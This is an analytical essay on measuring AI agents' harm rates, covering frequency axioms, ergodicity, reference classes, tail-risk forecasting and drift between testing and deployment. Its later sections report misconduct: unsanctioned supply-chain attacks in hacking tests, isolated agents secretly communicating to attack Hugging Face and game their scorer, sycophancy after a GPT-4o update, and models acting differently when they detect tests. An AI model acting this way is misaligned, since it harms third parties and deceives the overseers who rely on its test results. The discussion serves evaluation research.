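Most of the proof is devoted to showing that only a sequence's limiting frequencies matter. For example, two agents might each complete 90% of their tasks and fail harmlessly on the rest, but in different orders. Each record is a shuffle of "success for ever" and "failure for ever", by a mixing sequence in which zeros have frequency 0.9. Because both records shuffle the same two sequences with the same frequency, A3 makes them equally good. For records that also contain serious harms, Hu separates one outcome from the others, applies the two-outcome result to what remains, and uses A3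 again. Repeating this step extends the result to any finite number of outcomes. Since only frequencies matter, each sequence can then be treated as a lottery, and the older theorem supplies the utilities.

### Order and early performance

Under A3, the two mixing sequences can differ as long as their frequencies agree. According to Hu, this is why every trial counts equally. Let s and t both be "x for ever" and let w be "y for ever". Shuffling s with w by 0, 1, 0, 1, … gives x, y, x, y, …, and shuffling t with w by 1, 0, 1, 0, … gives y, x, y, x, …. Since s and t are identical, A3 implies that the two results are equally good.

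Preferring good outcomes sooner violates A3. If x is worth 1, y is worth 0, and the evaluator weights each trial at 99% of the one before, then an endless alternation of x and y has a total value of about 50.25 if it starts with x and about 49.75 if it starts with y. Discounting of this kind is common in economics.

Order still matters when it changes the limiting frequencies. The earlier rearrangement of 0, 1, 0, 1, … into 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, … changed the limiting frequency of ones, so it would change Hu's ranking too. A3 makes order irrelevant only between sequences with the same limiting frequencies.

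The axiom has a stronger consequence for a system that changes. Suppose one agent does serious harm on 5% of its first 10,000 tasks and settles at 0.1% after an update, while another has a rate of 0.1% from the start. If their other frequencies are the same, Hu's theorem ranks the two agents equally, even though the first did serious harm about 490 more times.

### Harms with limiting frequency zero

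The first case in Hu's proof is a sequence in which one outcome, x, has a limiting frequency of 1, though other outcomes can still occur. Hu treats it as a shuffle of "x for ever" with the exceptions, using a mixing sequence whose zeros have frequency 1. Hu then compares it with a shuffle of the same ingredients by 0, 0, 0, …, which never reaches the exceptions and so gives "x for ever". A3 makes the two shuffles equally good.

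Judged by the long-run relative frequency of completed tasks, an agent that wipes a million databases and then always succeeds is as good as one that succeeds from the start. This can be true even if the harms never stop. Suppose an agent does serious harm on tasks 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and completes all the others. It causes harm 1,000 times in its first million tasks and 10,000 times in its first hundred million, but the relative frequency of harm after N tasks is about 1/√N, which tends to zero. If a harm has utility −50 and a completed task has utility 1, each harm loses 51 units of utility compared with completing the task. The total loss grows without limit, but the average loss per task tends to zero.

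When a = 1, EU3 is trivial, since it only repeats its assumption that q is at least as good as p, but A3 is a substantial claim, because a mixing sequence in which zeros have frequency 1 can also contain ones. The result would still hold if the theorem excluded this case, which would be the natural repair.

To see why, let s be one harm followed by success for ever. Shuffling s with "harm for ever" by 0, 1, 0, 1, … gives

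harm, harm, success, harm, success, harm, …

Shuffling "success for ever" with "harm for ever" by 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … gives the same sequence. Zeros have frequency one half in both mixing sequences, so A3 applies, and s must be as good as success for ever. The argument works because one extra harm can't be told apart from the others in a stream that already contains infinitely many. An evaluator who objects to ignoring the extra harm therefore has to reject A3.

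Making the utility of harm more negative does not help, since any finite number multiplied by zero is zero, and continuity rules out an infinitely bad outcome. Expected utility for lotteries also gives no weight to an outcome with probability zero. But with a finite list of outcomes, it is natural to read "probability zero" as "will not happen", whereas an outcome with a limiting frequency of zero can still happen.

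### Finite records

Hu also proves a version for finite sequences, which are closer to what an evaluator will have. The sequences can differ in length, so he repeats each one until all the lengths match, then shuffles them. If s is (x, y), t is (x, x, y), and the mixing sequence is (0, 1), the shuffle has 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 places. Six come from s and contain three xs, and six come from t and contain four. The share of x is 7/12, which is correct for an equal mixture of 1/2 and 2/3.

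The first three axioms carry over, and Hu adds a fourth, AF4, under which a finite sequence is exactly as good as any number of repetitions of itself. An evaluator who satisfies all four axioms ranks records by their average utility per trial.

A rare catastrophe counts in this version, since one harm in 1,000 otherwise successful tasks reduces the average from 1 to 0.949. But AF4 also implies that one harm in 100 tasks is as good as 10,000 harms in a million. This does not matter when an evaluator compares two agents on the same workload, because the agent with the higher average also has the higher total. If a regulator will close the company after a second accident, the number of accidents matters as well as their frequency, and the evaluator should reject AF4.

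Finite sequences have rational frequencies, and the utilities in this version are rational too. Hu adds that the randomness requirement does not apply here. He considers that a drawback for a frequentist but an advantage for expected utility theory, which can then cover finite experience.

Neither version ranks infinite sequences whose frequencies never settle. Suppose an agent succeeds once, fails twice, succeeds four times and fails eight times, with each run twice as long as the last. Its failure rate keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds. Hu's completeness axiom covers only sequences whose frequencies converge, so it does not require the evaluator to compare this record with any other.

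A few such sequences would be easy to rank. If three outcomes have utilities 1, 0 and 0.5, an agent could produce ever longer runs of the third outcome, separated by equally long runs in which the first two alternate. None of the three frequencies would converge, but the average utility would converge to 0.5. Hu's theorem doesn't cover even this case, because it requires every outcome to have a limiting frequency.

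### Does randomness matter?

Hu calls von Mises's randomness requirement inessential. He says his theorems also hold if the sequences must be random in Martin-Löf's sense, provided that the evaluator only shuffles "independent" random sequences. He omits the proof from the paper but offers the precise definitions and results on request.

Randomness matters more with a simpler way of mixing sequences, which Hu considers but does not adopt. This method keeps each chosen outcome in its original place and discards the others. For example, the fifth outcome of the mixture is the fifth outcome of s if m has a 0 in its fifth place, and the fifth outcome of t if m has a 1 there.

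In the earlier example, s is x, y, x, y, …, t is y, x, y, x, …, and m is 0, 1, 0, 1, …. The simpler operator takes the first term from s, the second from t, the third from s, and so on, so every term of the mixture is x. If m is 1, 0, 1, 0, … instead, every term is y. The frequency of x in the mixture can therefore be 1 or 0, even though both values in each of s, t and m have a frequency of one half.

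Suppose a router, which is software that decides which AI model handles each task, can choose between two models. One fails in every odd-numbered hour and the other in every even-numbered hour, so each fails half the time. A router that switches models every hour will never fail if it starts with the model that works in the first hour, and will always fail if it starts with the other. An evaluator who averaged the two models' failure rates would predict a failure rate of one half in both cases.

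Hu's shuffle operator gives one half because it treats each model's outcomes as a queue, in which each call takes the next outcome no matter how much time has passed. This is reasonable if a model's performance depends only on how many tasks it has done, but wrong if performance depends on when the model is called, as it would with server load or a developer's weekly updates. For changing systems, the operator that Hu set aside often looks more realistic than the one in his theorem.

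Requiring randomness restores the correct frequencies for the simpler operator, but Hu had not found a proof that preferences then depend only on frequencies. His existing proof requires recovering the original sequences from the mixture, which is impossible here because the mixture discards part of each input.

The sequences must also be independent of one another. Suppose one model's record is a random sequence of successes and failures with frequency one half, and the other model succeeds exactly when the first fails. Each record is random on its own. But a router that happened to switch to the second model exactly when the first would fail would have a random-looking schedule and a perfect record, which testing each model alone would not reveal.

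### Payoffs that compound

Averaging utilities over trials suits outcomes whose values add up, but gains and losses of money often multiply. The physicist Ole Peters has used this difference as the basis for a broad attack on economics. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019), he considers a repeated coin toss in which heads increases a player's wealth by 50% and tails reduces it by 40%. The expected growth factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, a gain of 5% a round. But over the long run a single player gets about as many heads as tails, and one of each multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. She therefore loses about 5% a round, since √0.9 is about 0.949.

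After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 2.25, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.36 times the original wealth. Their average is 1.1025, but three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds, average wealth is about 130 times the original, while median wealth is about 0.5% of the original. Only about 14% of players are ahead. A tiny number of very lucky players keep the average high.

Peters calls a quantity ergodic if its average over time equals its expected value, a looser use of the word than for stationary processes. In this gamble, wealth is not ergodic, but the change in its logarithm is, and it averages about −0.053 a round. Peters argues that economists wrongly assume ergodicity when they use expected values, and then attribute the resulting errors to people's psychology. In his view, an expected value averages over parallel copies of a person, who cannot share their winnings with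 each other. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, had already argued that expected values are meaningful only when there is an actual group to average over or the system is ergodic. A large group of players who pooled their wealth after every toss would gain about 5% a round.

Peters proposes that an individual maximise the long-run growth rate of her wealth. In gambles that multiply wealth, this gives the same choices as Bernoulli's logarithmic utility. Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, extend the result to other kinds of growth. They look for a function of wealth whose changes are ergodic, and show that maximising growth and maximising expected utility agree if the person's utility is that function. The function is wealth itself if wealth changes by adding fixed sums, and the square root of wealth if fluctuations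 grow with the square root of wealth.

*Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) replies that expected utility makes no assumption about what happens over time. It ranks probability distributions and applies to a choice that one person makes once. She has to imagine outcomes that will not occur, but so does anyone who makes a decision under risk. Nobody has to receive the expected utility itself. This answers Peters's general charge. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms do not involve repetition, and a person with logarithmic utility would refuse the coin toss.

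An evaluator who relies on Hu's theorem cannot use all of that reply, because Hu does compare outcomes over endless repetition. His theorem can still handle the gamble. If the utilities are 0.5 for heads and −0.4 for tails, the long-run average is 0.05 and the gamble looks good. If they are instead the logarithms of 1.5 and 0.6, about 0.405 and −0.511, the average is −0.053 and the gamble looks bad. Both sets of utilities satisfy A1–A3, and both calculations give heads and tails a frequency of one half each. To choose between the two sets, the evaluator has to know how the payoffs combine, and she cannot learn this from the frequencies.

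Growth rates have the same weakness as long-run averages. If a player gets one extra tail at the start, her wealth at every later time is 60% of what it would otherwise have been, but her long-run growth rate is unchanged.

Doctor and colleagues give an example to show that growth rate can be a poor guide. A person has $10,000 and faces three rounds. Under process A, each round divides her wealth by 1,000 for certain, so she ends with almost nothing. Under process B, each round multiplies it by 10, except for a 1-in-10,000 chance of dividing it by 10 to the power 200,000. Her probability of ending with $10 million under B is more than 0.999, and virtually everyone would choose it. Yet A has the higher average growth rate because, on a logarithmic scale, the loss in B is so large that it outweighs the likely gains despite its tiny probability. Peters could answer that three rounds are not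 the long run. The example also counts equally against logarithmic utility, since someone with that utility function would choose A too, but expected utility theory allows her to have a different one.

A portfolio problem in Toda (2023), *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, shows how much that freedom matters. An investor divides her wealth between a safe asset with return r and a stock with expected return μ and volatility σ. To maximise growth, she should put a fraction (μ − r)/σ² in the stock. Under expected utility with a common family of utility functions, the fraction is (μ − r)/(γσ²), where γ measures her aversion to risk. If the stock is expected to return four percentage points more than the safe asset and has a volatility of 20%, an investor maximising growth would put all her wealth in the stock, while one maximising expected utility with γ = 2 would put in half. The two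 theories agree only when γ = 1, which is logarithmic utility. Toda calls Peters's approach pseudoscience on the grounds that it makes few testable predictions, though he accepts that the portfolio formula is one.

Peters also cites an experiment by a Copenhagen group led by the neuroscientist Oliver Hulme. In each of two conditions, participants received about $150 and made 312 choices between gambles. The gambles were for fixed sums in one condition and for fixed percentages of wealth in the other. All participants chose more cautiously with percentages, as growth maximisation predicts. Doctor and colleagues object that the experimenters paid out on only ten randomly chosen rounds in each condition and capped final payments at about $560. Participants could not work out the probabilities of their final payments, especially in the percentage condition, and people tend to be more cautious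 when probabilities are unclear. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for either theory.

Similar questions arise in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, usually its expected total. According to *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023), maximising the expected total produces fragile behaviour when rewards are not ergodic. The paper's method uses data to learn a transformation that serves the same purpose as the logarithm in the coin toss, then maximises the expected change in the transformed total. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that learning such a transformation requires the rewards from a whole run, so it suits only algorithms that wait until a run ends to update.

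### Outcomes that end the sequence

No loss in the coin toss is final, because none reduces wealth to zero. If one did, the logarithm of wealth would be minus infinity, and no finite utility could represent that result. Serious harm by an AI agent can be similarly final if it leads the company to withdraw the agent or to close.

Suppose that the first serious harm ends an agent's use for good. An evaluator can continue the sequence by recording "withdrawn" for every later task. Suppose also that two agents have chances of 0.001 and 0.1 of doing serious harm on each task, independently of earlier tasks. With probability 1, each will eventually do harm, and its record will contain only "withdrawn" from then on. That outcome has a limiting frequency of 1 for both agents, so they rank equally under Hu's theorem. But the first agent lasts for an average of 1,000 tasks and the second for ten. The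 first has a 90% chance of completing 100 tasks without serious harm, while the second has about one chance in 38,000.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use a different objective for irreparable mistakes. Each round's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the learner tries to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. For the safer agent, the product is 0.999^100, or 0.90, over 100 tasks and 0.37 over 1,000.

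Multiplying the chances distinguishes the two agents over any finite number of tasks, but it requires a probability of harm for each task. An agent's own record can't supply that probability as a long-run frequency, because the record ends at the first harm. The evaluator would have to count harms across many copies of the agent or many separate deployments.

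## What is repeated when an AI system is trained, tested or deployed?

Before an evaluator can calculate a harm rate across many copies or deployments of an agent, she has to decide which trials to count. If an agent wipes a database during a task, that task can be counted among all the tasks the agent has done, its database tasks, the tasks done that month, or the tasks done by any agent from the same developer. Each of these sets may have a different harm rate. The set of trials used to calculate a frequency is called a reference class, and the problem of choosing one is the reference class problem.

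The choice of trial can reverse a comparison between two models. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. In simulated hacking exercises, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software it had no permission to touch in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a simulation of 54,218 tasks in which Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour and Sol received 73. The two tests used different trials and counted different outcomes, so both results can be correct. An evaluator choosing between the models has to judge which test is more like the work she plans to give the model.

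No rule could divide an ideal reference class into parts with different frequencies, a requirement close to von Mises's second axiom. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* points out that nobody can find or verify such a class with finite data and computation, because the requirement covers every possible way of dividing the data. Definitions of randomness based on collectives share this difficulty. The paper also argues that when we predict many individual probabilities at once, statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem across the whole set, though they cannot solve it for any one individual.

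We still have to choose a reference class when we treat probabilities as degrees of belief. Suppose someone following Ramsey's advice about toadstools is holding a small yellow one from a pine wood. They have to decide whether to count the unwholesome ones among all yellow toadstools or only among small yellow ones from pine woods.

For an AI system, there are at least four sequences to consider.

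| What is repeated | What stays fixed | What varies | A decision that the frequency could inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses to one prompt | Model, prompt and sampling settings | Random numbers | Whether to block the prompt, or ask several times |
| Tasks from a test set | Model and test procedure | Tasks and random numbers | Which model to use for similar tasks |
| Uses in deployment | At most, the version of the model | Users, requests, files and server load | Whether to keep the agent in service |
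| Training runs | Data and training procedure | Starting values and order of the data | Whether to adopt the training procedure |

### Responses to one prompt

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the software can generate a number between 0 and 1 and write the first token if the number is below 0.7, the second if it is between 0.7 and 0.9, and the third otherwise. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The probability of harm is the sum of the probabilities of all harmful responses.

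In this sequence, the probability comes first and the frequency follows from it, which is the opposite of what von Mises wanted. If the draws are independent, the frequency of harm will converge to the calculated value with probability 1, by the law of large numbers. Sometimes counting is unnecessary. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence directly from a model's token probabilities. They had to count to estimate the probability of harmful instructions in any wording, because there are too many wordings to list, so they sampled 100 or 500 responses to each prompt.

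The sampling settings have to stay fixed too. One of them, temperature, controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 squares the three probabilities above and rescales them to add up to 1, so they become about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. A harmful response that begins with the third token is then about a fifth as likely to start. At a temperature of zero the software always writes the most probable token, so the frequency of harm should be either 0 or 1.

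In practice, responses can vary even at temperature zero, because rounding can make a computer's result depend on the order of the calculation. With 16 digits of precision, (10¹⁷ + 1) − 10¹⁷ gives 0, but (10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷) + 1 gives 1. A server that handles several customers' requests together may add the same numbers in a different order when it is busy. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding difference can change which one is chosen. A selection rule that takes only the responses from busy hours might therefore change the frequency, even though the model and prompt are the same.

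The deterministic program that usually supplies the random numbers is called a pseudo-random number generator, and it starts from a number called a seed. A toy generator might multiply the previous number by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 0, it produces

0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9

and then repeats. Every number from 0 to 15 has the same frequency, but the rule "take every second number" selects only odd ones. Good generators have vastly longer cycles and no pattern that simple, but anyone who knows the program and the seed can still predict every number. Their output is random only relative to a limited set of rules. This is usually enough for an evaluator, because customers do not know the seed and cannot use it to pick the safe responses.

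Sampling a model's responses directly is a poor way to find rare harms. If a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of giving a harmful response to a prompt, 500 responses will contain no harm about 95% of the time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, report estimating probabilities of this size from 500 samples with importance sampling. They take responses from a deliberately unsafe model, in which harm is common, and weight each one according to how likely the tested model would be to produce it.

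For example, an unsafe model might give a particular harmful response with probability 0.2 and the tested model with probability 0.0001. About 100 of the 500 samples would contain the response. Each would count as 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005 of a harm, so the estimated rate would be 100 × 0.0005/500, or 0.0001. The tested model need not have produced any harmful responses, because the method estimates a limiting frequency from calculated probabilities rather than from the model's record. The method can miss kinds of harm that the unsafe model rarely produces.

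A precise rate for one prompt can justify blocking that prompt, but it says little about other prompts.

### Tasks from a test set

An evaluator who draws tasks at random from a fixed list, always with the same model and procedure, can expect the frequency of harm to settle at the average probability of harm across the list. That average depends partly on which tasks the list's author chose. Doubling the share of database tasks, for example, would change it even if the agent stayed the same.

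Souly and colleagues asked a language model to write 100 scenarios and told it which kinds of situations were likely to provoke the behaviour they were studying. In each scenario, an agent is attempting a difficult hacking exercise and its earlier attempts have failed. Its instructions list the parts of the network it may attack, but it also seems to have internet access by accident. Other language models simulated the network and the internet, so no attack could reach a real target.

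Souly and colleagues ran each scenario five times and looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that the target relies on. In a typical attack, the agent noticed that the target used some open-source software, wrote malicious code, created a false identity and asked the software's maintainer to accept the code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates of complete attacks as 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol. GPT-5.5, an older model that the researchers tested on fewer scenarios, completed none.

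The scenarios were meant to provoke attacks, and the researchers had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block them, so a company that uses Astra should not expect it to attack someone in 29% of tasks. Even for these scenarios, the figure may be too low, because some runs used up their budget while the agent was still stuck at an earlier stage, such as creating an account. The researchers add that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

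Small changes to the instructions had a large effect. On the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most often in early testing, it made complete attacks in 26 of 50 runs. The researchers then added a sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, and the count fell to 4 of 49. In a test set that mixed the two versions, a rule that took only the runs with the extra sentence would select a sequence with an attack rate of 8%, compared with 52% for the runs without it. Someone who deploys the agent can use this difference by adding the sentence.

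Pooling several models hides differences in the same way. In an earlier test, AISI ran a single hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. The pooled rate of 8% may not be the rate for any one model. Of the 19 actions in those runs, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its filters off, took the other two.

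The number of runs can also make a test look more precise than it is. Five runs of one scenario share all its details, so their outcomes are likely to be more alike than those of five different scenarios. If all 500 runs in the Astra test were independent, a rate of 29.2% would have a 95% confidence interval from about 25% to 33%. If the five runs of each scenario always agreed, there would be only 100 independent results, and the interval would be about 20% to 38%. Even then, the top of Sol's interval would be only about 11%, so Astra's higher rate is unlikely to be due to sampling chance. The test is good evidence for ranking the two models on scenarios like these, and OpenAI can use it to decide where it needs safeguards.

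### Uses in deployment

The sequence that matters most to an evaluator is the agent's actual use, which is also the one she controls least. At most, the model version stays fixed, and only until the developer updates it. Nobody draws the requests at random from a list. The frequency of harm may well settle for a while if the same customers keep asking for the same kinds of work, but no theorem guarantees this. Sorting tasks by customer, type or month could change the frequency, as sorting out the database tasks did in the earlier example.

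An evaluator can use a deployment record to decide whether to keep an agent in service, but she has no such record when deciding whether to release it. She can instead run the agent on prompts like those it will receive. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's deployment simulation does this but loses resolution when events are rare enough. For example, a one-in-a-million harm has only about a 5% chance of appearing in a simulation of 54,218 tasks, but it will occur about once a day in a service that performs a million tasks a day.

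Jones and colleagues try to forecast such harms from a much smaller test. They start with each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that a response to it will show the behaviour in question. Even when no response in the test is harmful, some prompts come closer than others. The researchers look at how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of prompts and extend the trend. They expect the logarithms of these probabilities to follow a power law:

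−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

Here Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds, and C and k are constants that the researchers fit to the ten highest values in the test. In a made-up example, the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in prompts reduces the size of the exponent from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its earlier value. Two more tenfold increases would reduce it to about 2.67 and then 1.78, so the forecast would be about 1 in 460 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 1 in 60 for the riskiest in 100,000.

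Harm can also be likely when no single prompt is dangerous. If the prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ and each gets one response, the chance of at least one harmful response is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

With 100,000 prompts that each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of producing harm, this comes to about 63%.

The researchers checked their forecasts on simulated deployments. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of misuse among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their forecasts for the riskiest prompt underestimated its probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the test prompts instead of only the riskiest ones.

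With a possible error of a factor of ten, a forecast harm rate of 0.002 for the agent in the running example could mean a true rate anywhere from 0.0002 to 0.02, a range that includes the break-even rate of 0.006. The forecasts also assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, which was true by design in these experiments. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) shows that the method can badly underestimate the risk if the test lacks a rare kind of input that occurs in deployment. With real user prompts marked as toxic, the method underestimated the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word for all eleven language models in the study. The paper's remedy is to fine-tune the model (train it further) so that its failures are easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60.

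The forecasts of Jones and colleagues are useful for deciding whether a release needs more safeguards. They extend a frequency to more trials of the same kind, but the evaluator still has to know what kind of trials the deployment will contain.

### Training runs

Training has random elements too. A seed typically fixes the model's starting values and the order of the training data, so a developer can repeat the same procedure with another seed and get a different model. Each trial is then an entire training run, and its outcome is the harm rate of the resulting model.

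Suppose nine in ten models trained by some procedure have a harm rate of 0.002 and the rest have a rate of 0.032. The average rate is 0.005, so if every model completes 90% of its tasks, the procedure gives an average expected utility of 0.65 per task, above the older tool's 0.60. But a customer receives only one model, whose expected utility per task is 0.80 nine times in ten and −0.70 otherwise. If she can find out which kind she has and use the older tool in the bad case, her average rises to 0.78.

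The average over training runs is therefore mainly useful to the developer, who has to choose a training procedure before knowing which model it will produce. For a customer with a finished model, tests of that model are more useful. A million tasks may measure one model's harm rate very precisely, but they still cover only one training run, so they are weak evidence about the procedure.

The sequence of repeated training runs is usually short. Training a model at the largest scale costs so much that a developer has little reason to repeat a successful run just to measure the variation. If the developer changes the data or the procedure for the next model, training it is not a repetition. Smaller models are cheaper to train many times, and their harm rates may well settle over enough random seeds, but applying those results to large models requires assuming that large models vary in the same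 way.

### How many clean trials are enough?

An evaluator who has chosen a sequence and observed no harm will want to know how high the harm rate could still be. If the trials are independent and each has probability h of harm, the chance of no harm in n trials is (1 − h)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of h that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives

n × log(1 − h) = log 0.05 ≈ −3

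For small h, log(1 − h) is close to −h, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that h is below the break-even rate of 0.006, the evaluator needs about 3/0.006 = 500 trials without harm. If one harm occurs, she needs about 790 trials in all.

The bound means that if h were 0.006 or higher, a record this clean would occur at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that h has a 95% probability of being below 0.006, because assigning a probability to h would also require a prior degree of belief about h.

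A 500-task test that allows no harms also fails many agents worth using. An agent with a harm rate of 0.004, which is worth 0.70 per task, has only about a 13% chance of passing. To raise that chance to 80%, while keeping it at 5% for an agent with a harm rate of 0.006, the evaluator would need roughly 8,000 tasks and would have to allow some harms.

Expensive tests often have far fewer runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed AISI's hardest simulated attack on a company network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that weren't cut short. Sol, an older model, never completed it. This leaves little doubt that the newer models are better at the exercise, but 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 22%. A setup error also gave the Astra models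 more access to internal systems at the start than the researchers intended. Another thousand runs with the same error would have given a more precise failure rate for that setup, but wouldn't have shown how well the models do from the intended starting point.

The rule of three also assumes that the evaluator fixed the number of trials in advance and did not select the record because it showed no harms. If a developer tests ten models on 500 tasks each, and all ten have a harm rate of 0.006, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will cause no harm in its 500 tasks. If the developer then released that model and quoted its record, the 95% bound would be invalid. Testing the model on 500 new tasks would give a valid bound.

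Even a properly obtained bound applies only to the sequence the evaluator sampled. If the 500 clean trials contained no database tasks, they place no limit on the rate of harm in database tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

### Copies that fail together

A company can run a thousand copies of one agent at once and collect a thousand results in an hour. But the copies have the same parameters and so the same weaknesses. If an unusual file name makes one copy delete a folder, it will probably make the others do the same.

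A thousand copies, each doing one task a day, could have an average harm rate of 0.005 in different ways. If the harms are independent, there are about five a day, and more than 12 on only about one day in 500. The long-run frequency is the same if a faulty external service makes every copy do harm on one day in 200 and there is no harm on other days. But an evaluator who then tests all the copies on a single day has a 99.5% chance of seeing no harm. If she sees none, the rule of three would give her an upper bound of 0.003, which is below the true rate, because the rule treats her one day of observation as a thousand independent trials.

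Repeating a small set of tasks causes a similar error. If the evaluator's 500 clean trials are 100 tasks run five times each, and the five runs always agree, she has only 100 independent results and the upper bound is 0.03, five times the break-even rate.

Agents can also affect each other directly. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and meant to keep the agents isolated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to communicate through a shared store of software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them.

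Dividing 700 by 1,200 gives 58%, but this is not the probability that an isolated agent would attack Hugging Face, because the 1,200 include only agents that used the message board, and many of the attackers joined work that others had already begun. According to METR, the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone, often because some agents took part in experiments that put their own tasks at risk. When agents work together like this, in a test or in deployment, their results are not independent trials. To estimate how often a group of connected agents would mount a similar attack, an evaluator would have to count each group as one trial and repeat the test with many separate groups.

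## How does the behaviour of AI systems change between testing and use, and over time?

Upper bounds on an agent's harm rate, calculated from trials without harm, assume that the rate stays the same after the test. The rate can change for several reasons. Some of these changes could violate von Mises's limit axiom, which says that the relative frequency converges to a limit. Others could violate his randomness axiom, which says that applying a selection rule to the trials does not change that limit.

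| Cause of change | Example | Axiom it mainly threatens |
|---|---|---|
| New model parameters (weights) | An update makes a model more flattering | Limit, if updates never stop |
| Faults in the software that runs the model | Some requests go to the wrong servers | Randomness |
| New users and tasks | More people ask for personal advice | Randomness, and also limit if the mix keeps changing |
| Memory and long runs | A saved mistake leads to further mistakes | Randomness |
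| Reactions to the system | Customers check its work less often | Either |
| Signs that a situation is a test | A model does less harm in tests than in use | Randomness |

### Updates to the model

A single update need not violate either axiom. The limiting frequency does not depend on the tasks before the update, although those may be the only tasks the evaluator has seen. If the developer never stops updating the agent, the frequency may never settle, which would violate the limit axiom.

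On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

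OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. None of the tests it required for release measured sycophancy, and approval ratings were a poor substitute because flattery can raise them. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals in training, so the training and the A/B test may have shared this weakness.

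OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the sycophancy. Its account describes the change in behaviour but gives no figures for how often the model was sycophantic before or after the update.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which OpenAI published in June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues applied automated graders to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four successive models. Hateful content appeared in 11.4 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5, 38.0 from GPT-5.1, 17.8 from GPT-5.2 and 39.0 from GPT-5.4. The rates for unsafe help with self-harm, in the same order, were 5.6, 5.5, 5.0 and 3.7. Using each model's rate to predict the next one's would have worked fairly well for self-harm, but every prediction for hateful content would have been wrong by a factor of more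 than two.

### Faults in the serving software

A system's behaviour can also change while the model's parameters stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made responses from its Claude models worse in August and September 2025.

The first fault began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the problem worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix two weeks later.

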